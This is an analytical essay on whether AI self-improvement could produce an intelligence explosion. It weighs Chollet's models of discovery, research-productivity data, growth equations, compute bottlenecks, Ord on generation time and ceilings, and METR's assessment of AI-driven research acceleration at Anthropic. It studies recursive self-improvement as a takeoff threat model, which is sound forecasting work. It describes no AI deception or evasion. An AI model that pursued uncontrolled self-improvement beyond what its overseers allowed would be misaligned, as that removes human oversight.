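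A second AI can judge the first one's work, but it may miss the same errors. Zenil reports tentative evidence that models from the same family make similar errors. Chen and colleagues add that choosing a research direction takes more than verification, because someone first has to decide what is worth testing.

These findings support a limited form of the sceptics' argument. A closed loop could probably make AI code and training methods much more efficient, but there is less reason to expect it to improve an AI's judgement about which research to pursue. That judgement could still improve if the AI ran many projects and learned from the results, but the experiments would take time and compute.

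### Where would more data come from?

AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Some of this money pays for training environments, where a model can attempt a task many times and receive a score, as in a video game. The companies also generate their own data, which by some guesses uses about 20% of their computing power.

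Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, who takes an intelligence explosion seriously, expects these efforts to succeed. AI research is a convenient place to start because much of its code is easy to check and the human experts already work at AI companies. He also expects AI to find learning methods that need far less data, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. A system with such a method might need little real-world data to move into new fields.

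Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, doubts that the necessary data exist. Much of what AI researchers and chip engineers know is not written down, and some of the data would have to come from studies that nobody has run. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, collecting enough recordings would take months, and learning how to use them would take longer. He thinks many such delays could add several years to a takeoff.

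Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds training environments for AI developers. He says that to train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, the company needs experts in devising such attacks, and few are currently available to hire. He warns that anyone who expands too quickly will "just produce slop", though he accepts that this could change.

Reed's argument, like Chollet's about the environment, is weaker for software research, where an AI can run its own experiments and learn from every failure. Davidson's comparison with a teenage driver shows that much more efficient learning is possible, but not how soon an AI could discover how to do it.

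## Does the record of science show that self-improvement stays linear?

Science already resembles the loop that an intelligence explosion would need. Discoveries lead to better instruments, computers and methods, and scientists use these to make more discoveries. François Chollet argues that this loop has run for centuries without causing an explosion, and that AI research done by AI wouldn't cause one either.

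### Chollet's model of discovery

Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, argued that scientific progress is roughly linear even though the resources behind it grow exponentially. By the figures he cites, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, and grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he doubted that physics had advanced any more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He tried to explain this with a small simulation:

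1. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries.
2. Each discovery has a random impact between 0 and 100 and takes a random amount of effort between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely.
3. Researchers enter the field one after another, each with 100 points of effort to spend.
4. Each researcher chooses the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact for that effort.

On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246, because earlier researchers took the discoveries that were both important and easy. Chollet concluded that science gets exponentially harder within a field, and that exponentially growing resources roughly offset this, leaving linear progress.

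His own numbers suggest a gentler decline. If it were exponential, each researcher's impact would be the same fraction of the one before, and the third would have achieved only about 120 points. Under his assumptions, the total impact of the first k researchers is in fact roughly

816 × √k

This gives totals of 816, 1,154 and 1,414, close to the simulated 801, 1,111 and 1,357. The formula works until about 17 researchers have taken two-thirds of the field's total impact, and for longer in a field with more discoveries. Until then, four times as many researchers make twice as much progress. If the number of researchers doubled every ten years, total progress would double every twenty, which is exponential growth.

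Chollet then imagined an AI that studies AI and builds each finding into itself. Its speed depends on the total impact of its discoveries so far, but the impact of each new discovery is smaller than the last by a constant factor. If the factor is two, the impacts are 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and their total never reaches 2. The AI's speed therefore levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking. After N discoveries, its rate of progress is about

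C × K × f_t / (ΔT × f_i^N)

Here K sets the size of the early discoveries, C is the limit of their total impact, f_t describes how strongly impact speeds up research, ΔT is the time the first discovery took, and f_i is the factor by which impact shrinks with each discovery. As N grows, the rate falls towards zero.

The AI stagnates only because Chollet assumes that impact shrinks exponentially. If impact instead shrinks as slowly as it does in his simulation, the AI's growing speed exactly makes up for the smaller returns. On a fixed set of computers, the AI improves linearly until the discoveries start to run out, as it does in Naam's model when difficulty grows as the square of the level. If it gets more computers every year, its improvement accelerates.

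Chollet admitted he had no data for his distributions. He also accepted that progress could be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make, and that with an unlimited supply it would be proportional to effort. New paradigms can add to the supply, as the transistor did by making much of computing possible, but he treated paradigms as another finite pool with the same declining returns. A finite pool does run out eventually, but nobody knows how much of it is left for AI.

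### Bottlenecks that move

In a later interview, Chollet, in *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, explained the slowdown less formally. He described a device that measures its own acceleration and uses its engine to add more in proportion. Air resistance soon limits its speed. If someone removes the air, another limit takes over, perhaps the speed of light. In the same way, he said, "exponential progress triggers exponential friction" in science:

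- More researchers have to spend more time communicating with one another.
- Newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute.
- Experiments get more expensive because scientists have already done the easy ones.

He called this an intuition, not a mathematical proof, but he thought science was a very good model of what a self-improving AI would do.

The device could still gain enormous speed between the limit set by air and the limit set by light. The first two kinds of friction should also matter less for AI systems, which can copy what they know and may share their work faster than people. The third, the cost of experiments, would affect an AI too and is the most serious of the three for AI research.

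Chollet also suggested that science works like a market, with easy discoveries running out sooner when people invest more in a field. He thinks resources adjust to keep progress linear because the scientific community expects linear progress. If he's right, the linear trend partly reflects how much people choose to invest, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen if research effort grew much faster.

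In his 2017 essay, Chollet went further and claimed that no complex real-world system grows by a constant multiple at each step. Yudkowsky, in MIRI's reply, correctly pointed to world GDP as a counterexample, although steady exponential growth is not an explosion. Chollet also listed other self-reinforcing loops, such as robots that make better robots and empires that use their armies to conquer more territory. Yudkowsky answered that such loops run at very different speeds. The neutron chain reaction in a nuclear bomb is also a feedback loop, and the existence of slower loops does not make it safe.

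### Research effort in chips, crops and medicine

Economists have measured how much more effort progress now takes. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with its results in several industries and in the American economy as a whole. They were studying economic growth, not AI. Their main measure is

research productivity = growth rate of the result / effective number of researchers

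The effective number of researchers is spending on research divided by the typical wage of a highly skilled worker, so it also reflects money spent on equipment.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The growth rate stayed at about 35% a year, compounded continuously, from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it took more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain it. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate per researcher, therefore halved roughly every ten years.

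| Area | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 7% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6–10% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3–6% |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 5% |

The ranges for crops depend on how broadly one defines the relevant research. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell by an average of around 10% a year among publicly traded American companies, with large differences between companies. A follow-up by Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund found declines in China and Germany, and the blog Nintil cites their study as evidence that the problem isn't confined to the United States.

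Research productivity has fallen less steadily in medicine. In drug research, it had dropped about elevenfold by 2007, but it then partly recovered, and by the mid-2010s the overall drop was about fivefold. In cancer research, the years of life saved per unit of effort rose until around the mid-1980s and then began to fall. So ideas sometimes get easier to find for a while, perhaps because an early discovery makes the next ones possible.

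This is strong evidence of diminishing returns, but it does not show that progress is linear. In the 43 years that Bloom and colleagues studied, the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially, following Moore's law, by a factor of more than two million, while the number of researchers rose only 18-fold.

The result for chips also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the paper, asks why that should be the benchmark. If progress is measured by transistors added to a chip, each researcher contributed over 100,000 times as much at the end of the period as at the beginning. For crops, the choice of measure matters much less. Yields roughly doubled over half a century, so the same percentage growth added about twice as much grain per acre by the end. Research effort rose considerably more than that, so the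 gain per researcher fell on either measure.

### Are newer discoveries less important?

Chips and crops are technologies, but Chollet's claim is about science in general. He has since added a note to his 2012 post saying that a 2018 article in *The Atlantic* by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supplies the data for his hypothesis. Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, and Nielsen, a physicist and writer, asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and pick the more important one. From the answers, they estimated how often a discovery from one decade would be judged more important than a discovery from another.

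The economist Matt Clancy breaks down the survey results by field in *Science is getting harder*. Physicists gave their highest ratings to discoveries from the 1910s to 1930s, when quantum mechanics took shape, and mostly lower ratings to later ones. Chemists and medical researchers rated discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century above those from the first, with no clear trend after 1950. In the interview, Chollet summarised the ratings as flat in every discipline, which misses the fall in physics and the earlier rise in the other two fields.

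The survey also can't measure the total amount of progress. The Nobel committees award one prize a year in each field, however many good discoveries there are, so it only compares the quality of typical winners. Clancy has a good answer to this. The number of scientists and papers rose so much after 1950 that the best discoveries came from a much larger pool of candidates. If the average discovery was as important as before, the best ones should have become more impressive, but the scientists surveyed didn't think they had.

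The comparison stops at the end of the 1980s because too few later discoveries had won a prize, according to Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), which quotes the article. In physics, only three prizewinning discoveries were from after 1990 (UnHerd, 2018). This could mean that recent work is weaker, or that the committees are working through a long backlog of older discoveries. Collison and Nielsen concluded that science had slowed enormously "per dollar or hour spent", in a passage reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*.

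Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk later used citations instead of opinions in a 2023 *Nature* study (covered in WNYC Studios' *A Scientific Devolution*). They called a paper disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing the work it was based on, as if it had made that work obsolete. Suppose ten later papers cite a paper or its sources. If seven cite only the paper, two cite both and one cites only the sources, the paper scores (7 − 2)/10 = 0.5. Across 45 million papers, the average score fell steeply between the mid-1940s and 2010.

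Vincent Holst and colleagues challenged this result in 2024. A paper with no recorded references gets the highest score, because no later paper can be counted as citing its sources. Such papers are more common in the older records, often because their reference lists are missing from the database. Holst and colleagues found that most of the decline disappears when these papers are excluded, while Park and colleagues maintain that it survives the correction. I wouldn't put much weight on this measure until they resolve the disagreement.

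Clancy's other indicators don't have this flaw. For example, the variety of topics in the titles of scientific papers grew for most of the twentieth century, then levelled off and fell slightly. American patents that cite research also cite fewer recent papers than they did around 2000. Each indicator has another possible explanation, such as an ageing scientific workforce that prefers older work, but they mostly agree. Clancy concludes that discoveries of a given size have become harder to make, not that science is running out of them.

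Whether AI would face the same diminishing returns as human science depends on their cause. The science writer Philip Ball suggests that the problem may lie in how people run science, since cautious funding panels favour safe projects and young researchers have little incentive to take risks. UnHerd (2023) also argues that blaming a shortage of discoveries left to make understates the responsibility of scientists and their institutions. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, but he blames human bureaucracy and doesn't expect a single AI to have the same trouble. Such institutional problems can't be the whole explanation, because chip companies compete fiercely and don't depend on cautious academic panels, yet their research productivity has fallen faster than that of the economy as a whole.

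### Did the researchers themselves improve?

In Good's argument, each designer is more intelligent than the one before. Scientists have better computers and theories than their predecessors did, but they have the same kind of brain. Yudkowsky therefore doubts that one can infer from "squishy little brains yelling at each other" how AI would scale. His reason is close to what Clancy calls the burden of knowledge: researchers need to know more and more before they can discover anything new, and each has to learn it from scratch.

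Sceptics can still cite Chollet's point that most human ability lies in tools and culture, which have improved all along. Computers and the internet came out of science and made science faster, but no explosion followed. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher and also a sceptic, argues more broadly in *When Machines Improve Machines* that improving our machines means advancing the entire economy, which people and machines are already doing together. He accepts that economic growth has accelerated sharply in the past, but thinks recent trends give some reason to doubt that it will do so again.

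This is a reasonable answer, since better tools do close part of the loop. But a tool speeds up only the steps it performs. A computer can finish in seconds a calculation that once took months, but a person still has to decide what to calculate and what the answer means. Chollet's own account of moving bottlenecks implies that as computers improved, the slowest part of research should have become the work that only people could do, which is the part AI would take over. Another bottleneck, such as the supply of chips, would eventually slow the process again, but we can't infer from his argument how much progress would come first.

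Science also differs from Good's loop in how it gets more researchers. The chip industry could afford 18 times as much research because people bought far more chips, and it had to recruit and train its engineers one by one. If AI did the engineers' work, better chips would directly increase the number of researchers. Research effort had to grow by only about 7% a year to keep transistor numbers growing by 35% a year. The comparison is loose, because twice as many transistors don't give twice as many useful researchers, but the gap between the two rates is large. Economists use growth equations to work out whether a loop of this kind would speed up.

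## When do diminishing returns stop a feedback loop, and when do they only slow it?

Economists who study whether research can speed up further research often start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Several recent writers have adapted it to AI because it shows how steep diminishing returns must be to prevent an intelligence explosion.

### The growth model

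Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from each unit of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

speed at which A grows = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A takes about 1.3 times as long as the last.

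Human researchers don't multiply when software improves, but AI researchers do. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient then lets the company run twice as many of them, so L is proportional to A and the equation becomes

speed at which A grows = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A when λ is larger than β, so the loop accelerates when the returns parameter r = λ/β is above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

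| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns. When r is 1.5, the growing number of AI researchers more than makes up for this, so a sceptic can't refute an intelligence explosion just by showing that returns diminish. When r is 0.67, there is no explosion, but the loop doesn't stop either. A goes on growing, roughly as the fifth power of time, and still rises a thousandfold in twenty years. (Naam's early model, with difficulty growing as the square of the level, corresponds to an r of one half.)

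Ord uses r differently, for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. His r would be 1.2 in the left-hand column and 0.8 in the right-hand one. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but the values are not interchangeable. He also notes that the model describes a growing number of equally able researchers, not more intelligent ones, and treats it as something of a lower bound because an AI could also use its research to become more intelligent.

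The right-hand column also assumes that nobody buys more computers. A loop with r below 1 is too weak to explode, but it can still amplify growth that comes from outside it. If the stock of computers grows at a steady rate, software efficiency settles into steady exponential growth, with r/(1 − r) doublings for every doubling of computing power. For r = 0.67 that is two doublings, so a company that doubled its computers every year would make its software four times as efficient every year. If human researchers did the work instead and their numbers doubled every year, the software would become only about 1.6 times as efficient every year.

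### Logarithmic returns and the loop

Logarithmic returns sound fatal to an intelligence explosion. But each step of ability also makes the AI better at doing the research. Suppose that each step takes e^a times as much research as the one before, and multiplies the AI's research output by e^b. The time a step takes is the research it needs divided by the output, so

time for step n is proportional to e^(an) / e^(bn) = e^((a−b)n)

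Each step takes less time than the last if b is larger than a, and more time if b is smaller. In the next table, every step needs ten times as much research as the last, and only the steps' effect on research output differs.

| Step | Research needed | Time if output rises 5-fold per step | Time if it rises 10-fold | Time if it rises 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
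| 3 | 100 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 8 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 16 | 1 | 0.06 |

The returns to research are equally logarithmic in all three cases. The ratio b/a plays the part of r.

Felten's argument from chess depends on a different assumption about output. He supposed that a more intelligent designer produces only slightly better designs. If each step adds one unit to research output, so that output runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the fifth step takes 2,000 units of time and progress nearly stops. So he would be right if a step in ability adds to research output instead of multiplying it. A chart of chess ratings can't settle this, because it shows how much work each step takes but not how much the step helps with research.

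Nobody has a good measurement of b. Two METR researchers who helped build a model of the loop thought its most uncertain relationship was how much an increase in AI capabilities would speed up the discovery of better algorithms (METR, 2026).

### Estimates of r

If research effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates for some time, r in the model is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Bloom and colleagues found that for computer chips these rates were 35% and 7% a year, which gives an r of about 5, although having more transistors on a chip isn't equivalent to having more chip designers.

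*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), by an economist at the research organisation GovAI, collects the published estimates for software. Some come from Daniel Eth, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for Forethought. The others come from Ege Erdil and colleagues, and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
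|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Several fields | none given | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |

Chess, the sceptics' favourite example, has the only central estimate below 1. Language models, which matter most for today's AI, have the highest. Eth and Davidson concluded that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort needed to sustain that improvement is growing. According to Forethought's summary of their work, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the first AI systems able to do all AI development might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even without additional computers.

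The evidence is too weak for much confidence in that. Three of the five ranges extend well below 1, and all the figures come from a period when human researchers had more computing power for experiments each year. Ord also cautions that, although a value above 1 over some stretch of progress is evidence that the loop can accelerate, returns may be better or worse further along. A measurement over a limited stretch therefore can't confirm an explosion or rule one out without an assumption about the shape of the whole curve.

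### Can thinking replace computing power?

AI research needs people or AI systems to think of experiments and computers to run them. If the two can't replace each other, a company with millions of AI researchers and a fixed number of chips would soon have no work for most of the researchers.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose thinking and computing power start out equally plentiful and equally important, and then thinking increases a millionfold while computing power stays the same.

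| σ | Research output rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 |

When the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computers is below 1, they are complements, like cars and drivers, and the supply of computers limits progress however much thinking is added. They are substitutes when it is above 1.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out how this changes the condition for an explosion on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is 1, λ must first be multiplied by the share of research that depends on thinking. With a share of one half, the λ of 0.6 in the earlier example becomes 0.3, which is less than the β of 0.4, so the loop slows down instead of exploding. If σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if ideas get easier to find as the field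 advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion.

They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the laboratories could easily replace researchers with computing power, they should have responded by using much more of it per employee. The laboratories did so, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

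But AI models also grew enormously in those years, and an experiment on a small model in 2016 might reveal little about a large one in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which research depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

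So the same data give opposite answers, depending on what researchers need computing power for. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. The first version uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the estimate, and doing so changed the estimate completely.

Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they relied on one news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate in particular badly wrong. They also had to guess some of the wages and which chips each company was using. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in all their checks, but the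 first dropped to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe this result as similar, but it is just below 1, the point at which substitutes become complements.

Forethought argues that better algorithms ease the shortage of computing power because they also let experiments use less of it. This helps if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, but not in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because the same algorithms make the largest models more powerful and the experiments have to keep up with them. Small trials don't remove the limit either. If a trial a thousandth of the size is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many, but this is a one-off gain. To escape the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small trials. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some inventions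 show their value only at large scale suggests this would be difficult.

If the second estimate is right, it rules out an explosion driven by software alone, but not one driven by a slower loop in which AI also helps to produce more chips.

### Better AI or just more of it?

In the basic growth model, any brilliant researcher is worth some number of mediocre ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore divides progress in AI into two parts:

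- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is how much research AI gets done per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

Research needs all of its tasks, so the ones that only people can do limit its total output. With the values Tadepalli uses, AI that could do half the tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, even if the AI labour were unlimited. At 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times, and at 99% it is more than 130,000 times. More efficient AI can't raise output past these limits, so for growth to continue, AI also has to become able to do more of the tasks.

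Capability alone isn't enough either. A laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and enough computers to run the equivalent of 500 more could never do the work of more than 1,500 people, even if its AI learned to do every task. Learning new tasks would only divide the work of those 500 among more tasks.

An explosion on fixed hardware requires returns above 1 for both software efficiency and AI capability, so the lower return determines whether growth accelerates. Tadepalli estimates that software became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07 for efficiency. For capability, he used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. These had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes just under half of that growth to better software. He also estimates that each doubling automates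 about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. Together, these estimates give returns of 3.45 for capability.

Taken at face value, both conditions hold, but efficiency only just clears the bar. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, the results were:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
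| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

He says that the 49% is only the share of cases within ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, not a probability. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws.

The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates. The highest would put the returns at about 1.4, and the lowest, based on Gundlach and colleagues' count of improvements that work equally well at any scale, would put them at about 0.1. Counting computing power for experiments as part of research effort lowers the central figure from 1.07 to 0.8. The capability estimate has more room for error, but it depends on how common long tasks are in research, and Tadepalli had only 15 tasks longer than four hours to judge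 from. METR's tasks also have clearer goals and more automatic scoring than real research.

Tadepalli points out that his model contains no experiments, so it leaves out the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. That omission makes an explosion look more likely than it should. The model also leaves out two things that could make an explosion easier: AI with better research judgement than any human, and AI that does all of the research. The METR researchers considered shortages of data, experiments and computing power, and found the evidence for each less than overwhelming. They could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

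### Why generation time matters

In the growth model with r = 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 7.7 years. Physical limits would end the process before then, but Ord shows that this kind of growth is hard to achieve even before those limits take effect. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real self-improvement goes in steps, because each system has to be finished before it can help build the next one.

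Ord compares this with a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl gets louder in steps, each lasting about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe them well enough, but a step in AI development can take months.

If every generation takes at least a month, there can be no more than 24 of them in two years. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too, however large the improvements are. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if two things are true:

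- The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up to more than any finite amount.

Growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if the steps take a finite total time and their improvements add up without limit. Solomonoff's model, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, meets both conditions, and would still meet them if each step added only a fixed amount. Suppose instead that the generations take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the number of the generation). The thousandth takes only about nine hours, but the total time still grows without limit, so growth can't become infinite by a fixed date, however large the improvement in each step.

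An intelligence explosion requires only that progress keep getting faster for some period, so this result does not rule one out. If A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continues, growth keeps accelerating but A is still finite at every date. Ord thinks this is the normal case once one accounts for generation time. He notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise the word "singularity", also thought literally infinite growth was unlikely.

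Generation time probably can't shrink towards zero. An AI can rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. But this software is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and the gains from improving it soon run out if the model stays the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines takes decades. Forethought expects retraining to slow progress but not necessarily to prevent an explosion, because more efficient methods also shorten training. Ord agrees that training time can fall a long way, but expects it to reach a minimum eventually.

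What happens then depends on how much each generation adds. Ord finds it plausible that each improves A by a constant percentage. At 20% per generation, A grows by 44% a year if a generation takes six months, and about ninefold a year if it takes one month. On this assumption he expects the following sequence:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at today's sort of speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation time falls, so growth accelerates.
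3. Generation time reaches its minimum, and growth continues at a fast but steady exponential rate.
4. A approaches some upper limit and levels off.

Only the second of these stages is an intelligence explosion in the sense used here. AI might still improve a great deal during that stage, depending on how far generation time can fall.

### Possible ceilings

In the standard growth model, diminishing returns slow the loop but never bring it to a halt. Ord warns that this is a by-product of its simple form, since slightly more flexible equations easily produce a ceiling. One example is

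speed at which A grows = kA × (1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of what it would be without one. It falls to half when A is halfway to K, and to a tenth at 90%. Researchers far below the ceiling would therefore see almost no sign of it in their data.

Ord lists six places where an intelligence explosion might level off:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could lose a game in which the other side had too great an advantage.
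- **Resources.** The solar system has only one star, and spreading to others would be slow.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other program running on the same computers.
- **Training data.** Some knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on context, so an otherwise very intelligent system might have no way to learn certain skills.
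- **The starting point.** The first AI in the sequence may have weaknesses that stop the process before it reaches any of the other limits.

Ord doesn't estimate how high any of these ceilings is. The limit on resources is too remote to help sceptics much, while a shortage of data or a flaw in the first system could end an explosion soon after it began. Two explosions could also end at very different levels. Because it is hard to predict later progress from improvement over a short period, Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report how long each turn of the loop takes them, especially for training new models.

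## Does AI research itself show the slowdown that the sceptics predict?

AI systems already do much of the work at the companies that build them, so we can check the sceptics' prediction there. If each gain is harder than the last and AI's help doesn't make up for the added difficulty, progress should hold steady or slow down. The most detailed evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, where progress has sped up.

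### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, from 12 August to 29 October. The data covered benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, improvements in algorithms, and spending on AI agents. The evaluators also interviewed staff about 15 times, but did not try out the unreleased models.

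The team's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence too, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

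METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because, with diminishing returns and a dependence on ever more computing power, some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. The sceptics reason in much the same way. But METR is confident that the computing power used for training did not start growing faster, so something else must have changed.

This doesn't show that returns have stopped diminishing. If λ is 0.6 in the growth model, doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.2 times as much research labour, and more if ideas have become harder to find. A company can therefore speed up despite diminishing returns if its research labour grows fast enough, and AI may have provided the extra labour.

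The study also found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. If true, this counts against the claim that a shortage of experiments will soon stop the loop. However, the evaluators changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they saw more data, and say they are not confident in this finding.

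### How reliable is the figure of 1.9?

The confidence interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models, as the consultant Markus Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give anything from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. This index therefore has the same problem of scale as chess ratings.

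The earlier period matters just as much, because a slow start makes later progress look faster. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If its normal pace were 20% higher than measured, for example, the figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

The acceleration is also easier to see from inside the company. The blogger Zvi, who considers the risk from AI very high, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a single jump with the model Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the unreleased models also explain why the new estimate of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in its technical report on the model Haiku 5.5. The two figures rest on different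 sets of models, so the difference between them doesn't establish a trend.

The index may also overstate progress, because it consists of tasks with answers that are easy to check. AI companies can train their models on such tasks with clear feedback, so the models may have improved less at other tasks. But the index could instead be too pessimistic. METR cites evidence that the index has sometimes understated how much the models' practical effects were growing, and that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

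Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company had the right to redact anything not already public. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication that many of the conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks.

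Anthropic's published claims understated how much AI was speeding up its research, even though it was about to sell shares to the public and a company that is speeding up looks attractive to investors. In August it said publicly that the speedup was less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same document, Brinsa reports, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

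### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

An intelligence explosion requires AI itself to cause the acceleration. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the extra speed, roughly 80%, by October 2026. If research now runs at twice the old speed, AI would have added about 80% of the old speed and everything else about 20%.

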